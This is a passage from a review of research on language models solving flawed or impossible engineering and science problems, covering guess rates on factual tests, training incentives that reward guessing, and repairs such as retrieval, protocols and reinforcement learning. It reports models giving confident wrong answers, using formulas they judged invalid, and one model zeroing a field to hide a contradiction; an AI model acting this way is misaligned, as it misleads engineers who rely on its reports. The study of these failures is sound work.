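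| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, three of the models rejected impossible problems far more often. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve. The result for Opus 5 is consistent with the model usually having detected the flaw but lacking a suitable way to report it. This cannot fully explain the result for Opus 4.8, which had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses. The new format listed possible defects, including contradictory data and physically impossible data, and this list may have prompted models to check for them.

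Three models solved four or five fewer valid problems with the new format. Wrongly rejecting valid problems explains only a small part of this drop. Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer without rejecting any, and Opus 4.8 solved five fewer but rejected only two. The losses are small, and chance may explain some of them. Still, an engineer using this format with Sonnet 5.5 would have gained three rejections of impossible problems and lost four correct solutions.

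An explicit instruction to check the problem had a similar effect to the new format. On the flawed problems from nine of the pairs, five Anthropic models rejected the problem in 18 of 45 attempts with the original prompt, 43 with the instruction alone and 43 with the new format alone. However, these runs took place at different times, and Opus 5 had rejected 3, 6 and 9 of the nine problems in three runs of the original prompt.

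A model could also report a separate status for each answer, since a flaw may affect only some of them. With this format, Opus 5 rejected 17 of the 18 flawed disk problems in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, compared with 13 when it had to choose one status for the whole problem. In all 17, it still correctly calculated the speed at which the disk first yields. An explicit rule about when to reject also produced 17 rejections, so separate statuses may not be necessary. With so few problems, chance could account for either improvement.

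### The same gap in other subjects

Models also calculate tax from contradictory facts, even though they can find most of the contradictions when asked. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, added a conflicting fact to tax cases, for example that a couple files both jointly and separately. On these contradictory cases, the four models that were accurate on ordinary cases withheld an answer at most 15 percent of the time and returned the answer to the original case 63 to 76 percent of the time. When asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the same models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. The reply to the calculation could contain only a number or a blank, so a model that had noticed the conflict had nowhere to mention it.

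*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large difference for older models on faulty science questions. GPT-4 objected to 35 percent of them unprompted and to 88 percent when asked whether the question had a problem. Qwen2.5-72B went from 11 to 95 percent. These results cover only faulty questions, so a model that objected to every question would score 100 percent. The mechanics test guards against this by including valid problems, and the tax study does so by including unaltered cases.

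Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4's replies to find out what went wrong. In about 35 percent, the model did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25 percent, it answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest, much as the newer models did with the gauge reading. DeepSeek V4 Flash made a related mistake on the atmospheric science problems, often using a formula it had just judged invalid.

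Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked inside models for this separation between recognizing a flaw and refusing to answer. They gave 11 open models questions such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and examined the numbers representing each question inside the model before it began to answer. A single pattern in those numbers distinguished impossible questions from possible ones. In a random pair of one impossible and one possible question, the pattern was stronger for the impossible one about 94 percent of the time. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters had this pattern, but the models often answered the impossible questions anyway.

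The pattern was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, which may be why it did not stop them from answering. Strengthening or weakening it in four models changed how often they treated mathematics and programming questions as invalid, so it can affect the answer. Du and Hu studied questions that break a formal rule, which a trained reader can often spot at a glance. A 120 kN load on a beam looks ordinary until someone calculates the collapse load, so a model may have no comparable signal before it starts calculating.

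## How often leading models guess, and why training rewards guessing

Models also give wrong answers to factual questions when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, measures how often this happens with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test covers facts instead of calculations, so it is only indirect evidence about engineering. But large and small models from many makers get the same questions, so it is a useful check on whether more capable models guess less often.

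### How the test counts a guess

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and engineering. For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. The current set has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words without a search engine or other tools.

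Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The guess rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the "hallucination rate", covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

guess rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

It is easy to misread this as the share of all answers that are wrong. That share also depends on accuracy:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

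If two models each answer half the questions correctly, one with a guess rate of 59 percent gives wrong answers to 0.5 × 59 = 29.5 percent of all questions, and one with a guess rate of 4 percent gives wrong answers to 2 percent. The first model therefore gives almost 15 times as many wrong answers as the second.

### Results from fall 2026

The table shows four leading models, each at its highest effort setting. The overall score is the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge.

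| Model | Effort | Overall score | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | about 62 | above 65% | 59% | at most 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 60 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 59 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 50 | 48% | 4% | 2% |

The guess rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Two of the accuracy figures are inferred. Claude Opus 5.5 had a guess rate of 50 percent and a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these imply an accuracy of about 65 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy must be higher than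 Opus 5.5's.

The top three models in the table are within about three points of each other overall, but their guess rates are 59, 11 and 50 percent. Artificial Analysis also reports net scores by field, including science, engineering and mathematics. These scores combine knowledge with caution, so they don't give a guess rate for engineering questions.

The guess rate can also depend on the choice of questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guess rate of 15 percent for that model on the previous version of the test. A month later, the rate was 4 percent. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed over the same period, from 51 to 50 percent. A ten-point gap between two models might therefore disappear with different questions, but a gap of nearly fifty points probably would not.

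### Why the guess rate need not follow capability

If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines the other 25, its guess rate is 25/50, or 50 percent. If its successor correctly answers ten of the declined questions, the guess rate rises to 25/40, or 62.5 percent, although the new model makes no new mistakes. If the successor instead corrects ten of the wrong answers, the rate falls to 15/40, or 37.5 percent. Accuracy rises to 60 percent in both cases.

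Published results show both high and low guess rates at every level of knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39 percent of the questions correctly but had guess rates of 64 and 81 percent, respectively. In a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guess rate, at 1 percent. A model can achieve a low guess rate by declining almost every question, but it is then of little use.

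Size has no consistent effect among one company's models either. GPT-6.2 Sol, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed slightly less often (55 percent against 59). The order was reversed in September, when GPT-6.1 Sol guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra (54 percent against 51). A model can also guess often and still do well at physics. GPT-6 Astra led the October results on a set of research-level physics problems, solving 72 percent, while its guess rate on factual questions was 50 percent.

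The total number of wrong answers is more closely connected to capability, because a model cannot guess wrongly on a question it answers correctly. By its 2025 figures, GPT-5 answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reduced this to about 19 percent, with an accuracy of 63 percent and a guess rate of 51 percent. If the guess rate had stayed at 81 percent, wrong answers would still have fallen to 30 percent. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement and less guessing for the rest.

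Even this connection is loose, since Gemini 4 Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5 but also gives far fewer wrong answers. The lack of a clear link to capability is much better documented for the guess rate than for the severity of hallucinations in the heat-shield study. Unlike severity, though, the guess rate doesn't measure how far each wrong answer is from the truth.

### Why any guess beats a blank

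*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised them cannot work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

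Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often teaches models to guess at such questions, when it could teach them to decline. They attribute this to developers tuning their models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns zero. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining, even a random birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries.

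OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the effect with two of its models, both now old, on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

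The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. For a chosen confidence level t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70 percent sure loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it does better to decline. At exactly 75 percent, the two choices are equal.

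Applying different penalties to the fall 2026 results changes which model comes out ahead:

| Model | No penalty | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The second column is the published net score, and the others are calculated from each model's accuracy and guess rate, assuming it would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model told that a mistake would lose nine points might decline more often and score higher than the last column shows. The right column for an engineer depends on what happens to the answer. A wrong value does little harm if a colleague will check it the same afternoon, but one that goes unnoticed into a heat shield could do much more harm than nine right answers do good.

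Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, since a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards this. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of its overall index, and a low guess rate makes up another 5 percent. If Gemini 4 Argon answered another 100 of every 1,000 questions and got half of them right, its accuracy would rise by five percentage points, adding 0.5 points to its overall score. But its guess rate would rise from 4 to about 15 percent, subtracting about 0.55 points. If it got fewer than half right, its score would fall further.

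One commercial objection is that users would abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to even 30 percent of their questions, as Xing (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. In the fall figures, Gemini 4 Argon declined or only partly answered about 50 percent of the questions, Gemini 4 Carbon about 37 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 about 17 percent. These questions are deliberately hard, however, and a model would decline far fewer in everyday use.

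The incentive argument also does not explain why companies that compete on much the same tests have such different models. Scoring may push every developer towards guessing, but developers can evidently resist it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in November 2025 but a guess rate of 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a guess rate of 15 percent on the same test.

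### Reasoning training and abstention

Developers train models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions. This applies the same right-or-wrong scoring directly to the model, so by the incentive argument it should make models less willing to decline to answer.

Two studies from 2025 support the prediction. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao trained models in this way and then gave them mathematics problems made unanswerable, for instance by removing a necessary fact. Training could cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80 percent. When 10 percent of the training problems were unanswerable and models were rewarded for declining them, the models regained much of their willingness to decline and lost little accuracy on ordinary problems. This is good evidence that the rewards caused the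 change, since the training method was otherwise the same.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 datasets of questions that call for some kind of abstention. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out essential information, like a request for a column's buckling load that omits the column's length. On average, models trained to reason abstained 24 percent less than comparable models without that training. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, much as several models did with the impossible beam problems.

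Newer models show that a model can reason well without guessing often. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a guess rate of 92 percent, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra lowered this to 51 percent without losing accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon reached 4 percent at its highest reasoning setting. These figures do not refute the 2025 studies, because the figures compare finished products that differ in many ways besides reasoning training. The tests also differ, since an AA-Omniscience question has an answer that the model may not know, while most AbstentionBench questions have no answer that anyone could give with confidence.

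### The earlier finding about larger models

Concern that better models might be less cautious predates reasoning training. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 Nature paper, Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models. They tested the models on tasks that included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and based the difficulty levels on what people find hard.

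Larger models, and models that developers had refined with human feedback, gave more correct answers but also avoided far fewer questions. Early models often avoided hard questions or gave irrelevant replies, while later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers. Jones (2024), in a news report for Nature, wrote that for several refined models, wrong answers made up more than 60 percent of the answers that were not correct, which is essentially the guess rate. The models also still failed on some easy tasks, so users needed to check answers at every level of difficulty, and people who reviewed the answers often accepted wrong ones.

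All of these models are now obsolete, and the trend has not continued steadily. The fall 2026 models have far more knowledge than those of 2024, and their guess rates range from very low to about the level Jones reported. The older result is best read as evidence about how developers refined models at the time, since neither size nor training on human feedback determines the guess rate.

### Recalling a fact and choosing a formula

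A model that rarely guesses on factual questions may still choose the wrong formula. The penalty rule works only if a model's confidence is low when its answer is likely to be wrong. This is plausible for an obscure date, which a model either has or has not learned, but a standard formula is usually among the best-known facts in its subject. A model can be almost certain that it remembers Euler's formula correctly, and be right, but still apply it to a stocky column. A confidence threshold of 75 or even 90 percent might not prevent this error.

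This probably happens often, since DeepSeek V4 Flash usually failed to detect when an atmospheric science problem was outside the standard formula's valid range. A rule to decline when in doubt would probably have missed most of those cases. The rule should help more against fabrication, where a model has only part of an equation and fills in the rest, as Qwen 3.5 397B did when it made up an exponent for the width of a smoke plume.

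Caution about facts also seems to be separate from the ability to reject an impossible problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a guess rate of 92 percent, rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's flawed mechanics problems and none of the valid ones. A model can find out by calculation that a beam cannot carry a given load, but it cannot check its memory of a date that way.

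## Attempts at repair: supplied equations, written protocols and further training

Penalising guesses does little to stop a model from using a correctly remembered formula in the wrong place, so researchers have also tried to correct the model's choice of formula directly. Zheng and colleagues tried a searchable collection of equations, a written procedure and further training on the heat-shield problems. Ran, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training small models on their atmospheric science problems, with much tighter controls.

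### Looking up equations together with their conditions

Giving two models a one-page formula sheet had recovered only about a third of the marks they lost by choosing the wrong formulas. Zheng and colleagues then built a collection of 847 equations, correlations and physical bounds. Each entry gives an equation, the regime where it holds (a Mach number above 5, for example), any other conditions on its use, and what goes wrong when someone misapplies it. A similar entry for Euler's column formula would give the minimum slenderness at which it applies and warn that it overstates the strength of stockier columns.

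For each problem, a search program looks for clues to the regime, such as the Mach number, the temperature and the type of wall. It ranks equations that suit that regime above ones that merely resemble the problem. The model receives the problem with the best matches, and must choose among them and justify its choice against the stated conditions.

| Model | Composite score, unaided | Composite score, with retrieval | Fall in hallucination errors |
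|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2 | 57.3 | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 68% |

The last column shows the largest relative reductions for the weaker models, but the paper does not report how many hallucinations each model produced initially. A model whose errors fell 71 percent, from 20 to about 6, would still make more errors than one whose errors fell 38 percent, from 3 to about 2. The counts also rely on the judge's error labels, which no human checked. Zheng and colleagues write that wrong formulas also became much less common, but they give no marks for choice of formula with retrieval.

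A bigger concern is that Anderson's textbook supplied all 420 problems and was also one of the three sources for the equation collection, so the collection often contained the exact equation needed, probably in the same notation. An engineer with a problem from elsewhere might not find such a close match. Repeating the test with equations from only the other two sources would show how much this overlap helped.

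*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) offers some support from a different setting, simulations of several interacting physical processes that people wrote with a model's help. Supplying equations and regimes from the research literature reduced late-stage failures by 91 and 64 percent. This helped with wrong conservation laws, unsuitable approximations and chemical reactions placed at the wrong boundary, but it did not stop models from leaving terms out of an equation or making unit errors.

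Stating the mechanical limit in the prompt can work very well. In an experiment in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, three models accepted impossible beam and disk problems 66 times when the prompt contained a note without the limit, and only once when the note stated it. Two of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Luna, accounted for 25 of the 66, and none of those 25 replies mentioned a limit, so these models may never have calculated it. But someone has to work out the limit beforehand, which is most of the work of checking the problem.

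### A seven-step protocol

The second remedy is a set of instructions that Zheng and colleagues call the Engineering Calculation Protocol. It tells the model to:

1. State the flow regime and check that it is within the range of any formula it plans to use.
2. Choose the governing equation and justify it for that regime.
3. List the given values with their units and point out anything missing.
4. Check the dimensions before putting in numbers.
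5. Calculate, showing intermediate results.
6. Compare the result with known physical bounds.
7. Explain what the result means.

If the model cannot complete a step, it has to say so. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5's average marks, out of 2, with and without the protocol:

| Item | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of formula | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Reading of the given values | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Consistent units | 1.71 | 1.78 |
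| Accuracy of the calculation | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Physical plausibility | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| Stated and justified assumptions | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Interpretation of the result | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| Clarity of presentation | 1.74 | 1.81 |

The composite score rose by 7.2 points, but the score for choice of formula hardly changed, even though the first two steps are about choosing a formula. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern, gaining 0.02 and 0.04 on that score.

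Nearly four fifths of Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain came from plausibility, assumptions and interpretation. Zheng and colleagues designed the steps to match the marking scheme, so some of the gain came from the model writing down what earns marks. They do not report whether more of the final numbers were right.

The protocol may still help the person reading the answer. If a solution applies Euler's formula to the stocky column and includes the line "this assumes that the steel stays elastic", the reader has an assumption to check, which a bare 1,234 MPa would not provide. But the model can write the assumption and still use the formula, as DeepSeek V4 Flash often used formulas that it had just judged invalid. Zheng and colleagues point out that no protocol can supply an equation the model has not learned.

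### Fine-tuning on heat-shield problems

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Zheng and colleagues took problems from the training portion of their benchmark and wrote up to three variants of each. Some moved the situation to a different speed range, so that it needed a different formula. Others appeared to need one family of formulas but had conditions that required another. In the rest, the correct response was to state that the main formula did not apply and use a fallback.

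After training on these examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5's composite score rose from 71.8 to 81.5. The largest gains were in viscous interaction, from 18.3 to 46.5, and nonequilibrium flow, from 24.7 to 46.4. The gains in Newtonian theory and shock relations, where the model already did well, were about 3 points. The average mark for choice of formula rose by 0.26, about two thirds of what the model had been losing on that item.

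One would expect this pattern if the model had lacked specialist formulas and training supplied them. But the evidence is questionable because Anthropic does not publish Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they fine-tuned the model. They also list results for a fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash, whose weights are also unpublished.

The published overall gain of 9.7 points, to 81.5, does not agree with the results by domain. Each problem belongs to one domain, and weighting the domain scores by number of problems gives a rise of about 8 points, from 65.3 to 73.3. No other weighting reproduces the published figures. Only shock relations scored above 81.5 after fine-tuning, so an average of 81.5 would have to give most of its weight to high-scoring domains, which gained far less than 9.7 points.

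It is also unclear whether all the scores come from the test portion. Zheng and colleagues say they measured the gains on it, but the unaided scores for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the retrieval experiment match their scores on all 420 problems to two decimal places. If the "before" scores come from the whole set and the "after" scores from only the test portion, an easier test portion would look like an improvement. Zheng and colleagues also say they kept all the problems from a chapter in the same portion. If most viscous interaction problems come from one chapter, the model either had no original problems on that subject to train on or was tested on very few.

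The remedies overlap in their effects. These are the composite scores for the three models that received all of them:

| Model | Unaided | Fine-tuning | Retrieval and protocol | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.0 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 72.3 |

Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.1 with all three remedies scored higher than GPT-5.2 with none. They conclude that much of the gap between models comes from missing knowledge and working habits that can be fixed. They may be right, but part of the gain arises because the protocol matches the marking scheme, and GPT-5.2 also improved when it had the same equations to consult. The researchers describe the trials as pilots whose results may not carry over to other problems.

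### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Ran, Zhang and colleagues used it on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking off and no formula in the prompt. For each problem, the model writes eight programs. A computer runs them and gives a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each program then gets a weight

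A = (r − r̄)/s,

where r̄ is the average reward of the eight and s is their standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive weight more likely and programs with a negative weight less likely. If one of the eight is correct, it has a weight of about +2.5 and each of the others about −0.35.

If all eight are wrong, every r equals r̄, all the weights are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. The same happens if all eight are right. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

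1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

This is about 4 percent when p is 0.005 and 57 percent when p is 0.1. If a model never produces the right formula, training provides no signal to reinforce that formula.

The training worked well on problems that the models could sometimes solve. Ran, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 190 textbook problems and versions of them with new numbers. Its accuracy rose by about 24 points on problems from two textbooks that it had not trained on, and by 19 points on problems from neighbouring subjects such as hydrology and soil science. Random rewards changed accuracy by no more than 4 points in either direction, so the gains came from tying rewards to checked answers.

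They then trained both models on the mechanisms from the matched problems. A mechanism counted as learned if the trained model solved at least half of its problems outside the standard formula's valid range. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, excluding mechanisms that it could already solve at least half the time:

| Success rate before training | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Mechanisms learned |
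|---|---|---|
| below 0.5% | below 4% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 4% to 15% | 10 of 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 15% to 57% | 7 of 9 |
| above 10% | above 57% | 10 of 10 |

Qwen3.5-9B also learned all 16 mechanisms in its top group, but its results in the lower groups were less regular. The middle groups contained only three or four mechanisms each.

Before training, Qwen3-8B had failed all 1,280 attempts on each of 14 mechanisms, and Qwen3.5-9B had done the same on 5. Training repaired 3 of these 19 cases, including the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide forcing, which Qwen3.5-9B learned. A model that succeeds on average once in 2,000 tries will fail 1,280 times in a row about half the time, so a record of no successes does not show that success is impossible, and training gives the model many more tries.

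Ran, Zhang and colleagues then picked eight mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had failed to learn and extended the training, giving the model about ten times as many attempts at each problem, but it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, not one of roughly 8,500 attempts per mechanism earned a reward. A stricter reward, which gave full credit only to programs that also solved the matching problem inside the valid range, also made little difference.

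The training also carried over to new situations, but unevenly. On 46 textbook traps, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 35 to 55 percent. This was about the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model roughly thirty times its size, scored with thinking off, but far below what that model scored with thinking on. On mechanisms left out of its training, Qwen3-8B gained only 2 to 9 points outside the valid range.

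### Worked examples

If a model fails because it never produces the right formula, training it on a few examples that use the formula should help. Ran, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely solved and had not learned through reinforcement learning. They randomly assigned each mechanism zero, one, two or four worked examples, and repeated the assignment for a second training run.

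The model wrote its own training examples. It received a problem with the correct formula stated and wrote a program that solved it. Ran, Zhang and colleagues checked the program and paired it with a version of the problem that omitted the formula. The model trained on these pairs before the usual reinforcement learning.

Final accuracy outside the valid range was 61.3 points higher with examples than without (95 percent interval 38.5 to 82.9). The model learned 16 of the 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without. Because examples were assigned to mechanisms at random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of easy and hard mechanisms would be.

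In the first stage of training, one example raised accuracy to only 3.3 percent, but reinforcement learning in the second stage raised it to 55 percent. With four examples, the figures were 50.6 and 87.5 percent. The large gain from 3.3 percent is consistent with the arithmetic of mixed groups, because at that success rate nearly a quarter of the groups of eight contain a correct program that the model can learn from.

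A repeat of the experiment with Ministral 3 8B did not meet the criterion set in advance, a difference of at least 30 points with an interval above zero. Ministral learned 15 of the 18 cases with examples and one of the only three control mechanisms without examples. The difference was 50 points, but the interval ran from −20 to 94. The control it learned was the wrapping of wind speeds on a Doppler radar. General preparatory training on Ministral's own correct solutions had already raised its success rate on that mechanism from zero to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. This exception therefore agrees with the proposed explanation, but the repeat is too small to confirm the size of the effect.

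Training the models on questions whose answer was a one-sentence statement of the correct formula hardly helped. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points, with an interval from −9 to 20. When asked the same questions afterwards, the models never reproduced the sentence word for word, and they almost never used its content in their solutions. They may never have learned the formula, so the result does not show that they knew it and failed to apply it. Including the same kind of sentence in the prompt had closed most of the gap between problems inside and outside the valid range.

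### A teacher that has seen the formula

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is often a larger model, but Qwen3-32B reliably solved none of the 14 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had failed on, so imitating it would have helped little. Ran, Zhang and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B as the teacher and put the correct formula in its prompt, while the student's prompt contained only the problem.

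The student writes a program, and at each token (word fragment) the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to what should come next. The difference is

d = Σ T(v) ln[T(v)/S(v)],

where T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Suppose that in the carbon dioxide problem the next token could begin either a logarithm or a subtraction. If the teacher gives these 90 and 10 percent and the student gives them 1 and 99 percent, d is about 3.8. It would be zero if they agreed. Training reduces d, so the student gets useful guidance even when all eight of its programs are wrong.

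Ran, Zhang and colleagues looked at seven mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved outside the valid range but could usually solve when given the formula. Distillation raised its accuracy on them from 0 to 70.7 percent, and the model learned the same five mechanisms in both training runs. Accuracy stayed at zero when the teacher had no formula or had the formula for another mechanism. The gain therefore depended on the content of the formula, although the researchers ran each control only once.

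Worked examples and distillation were both tested on problems that used the same templates as the training problems with new numbers, which is a serious limitation. On the 46 textbook traps, the distilled models stayed below 10 percent, and models trained with examples scored only 3.8 points higher than similar models without them, a difference that could be chance. The traps did not match the mechanisms in the examples, so this was not a direct test of transfer. In the one case that Ran, Zhang and colleagues could trace, every model trained to subtract the weight of liquid water from a cloud's buoyancy did so perfectly on the template, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook thunderstorm problem that needs the same correction.

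### Better answers, worse judgement of validity

Ran, Zhang and colleagues scored how well a model judges whether a formula applies. The score is the percentage of problems outside the valid range for which the model called the standard formula invalid, minus the percentage inside the range for which it did the same. A model that calls everything invalid scores zero. After training on checked answers, the score fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B on the same mechanisms the models had learned to solve.

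One possible reason is that the models learned to always use the more general formula, which solves both versions of a problem without a check of the valid range. Accuracy inside the valid range did not fall, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The remaining errors also changed. Before training, 29.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers outside the valid range matched the standard formula's value. The share was 74.5 percent after training on checked answers and 16.1 percent after distillation. Ran, Zhang and colleagues caution that these shares cover different sets of mechanisms, because each kind of training left different ones unsolved. The shares do not show that any particular error became worse or harder to detect.

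The same shift appeared on mechanisms the model had not trained on, where the share rose from 31 percent to about 51 percent. Accuracy on those mechanisms changed little, so the shift there is less likely to come from a change in which problems went unsolved. The training may have removed calculation and programming errors, leaving answers computed correctly from the wrong formula.

Among wrong answers, the median error fell from 89 percent before training on checked answers to 46 percent afterwards. After distillation, it was 100 percent. But a 46 percent error from a textbook formula may be harder for an engineer to catch than a wildly wrong answer.

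Judgement scores on new mechanisms were 25 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B when training gave extra credit for a correct verdict on the formula's validity than when it rewarded only the answer. Ran, Zhang and colleagues did not count this as a confirmed result, because answer accuracy differed between the two kinds of training by more than the 3 points allowed in advance.

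### Rewards for correct physics

Another approach is to reward the physics in a solution as well as its final answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, show what can go wrong without this. In their example, a ball rolls along a horizontal rail and then down a curve into an electric field. A model wrote that one end of the rail was higher than the other, which led to a negative value for the square of the speed. It then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction, without going back to correct the mistake.

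In this method, the model first writes down the objects, laws and assumptions in the problem, and part of the reward depends on how well these match a reference list. Another part comes from automatic tests built from 147 templates of physical laws. A small model turns the solution into a program, and the tests check whether the program obeys conservation laws, whether its steps are consistent, and whether its output changes correctly when an input changes. The final answer counts for only a fifth of the reward.

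Changing an input can expose a wrong formula, as the steel column shows. At a slenderness of 100, raising the steel's yield stress by 10 percent takes the AISC value from 147 to 153 MPa, but Euler's formula gives 197 MPa either way. A test that checks whether the answer changes would catch the error. But whoever writes the test has to know that yield stress affects the answer for this column, though not for a very slender one.

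On PhysReason, a set of physics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.0 percent without further training, 32.8 percent after training on answers alone and 47.9 percent after training with the new reward. The best competing method, in which a model graded the solutions, reached 37.1 percent. The tests also gave partial credit to wrong solutions, which raised the share of groups with differing rewards from 70 to 91 percent and partly solved the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong.

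The reward accounted for only part of the improvement. The model had first trained on worked solutions rewritten to list the laws and assumptions, and without that step it reached only 37.3 percent. The tests rejected 4.9 percent of correct solutions outright. Their false-positive rate was 15.8 percent, mostly because of errors that no test covered, such as a wrong final simplification.

Shan Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, got a less encouraging result with simpler checks. A model trained with added credit for formatting, consistent units, well-formed symbols and conservation laws scored 4.9 to 8.9 points lower than one trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward on three of four open-ended tests, and about the same on the fourth. The comparison used one training run for each reward. The largest gap could partly be chance, because repeated runs varied a lot on that test, but the other two gaps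 are well beyond the usual variation.

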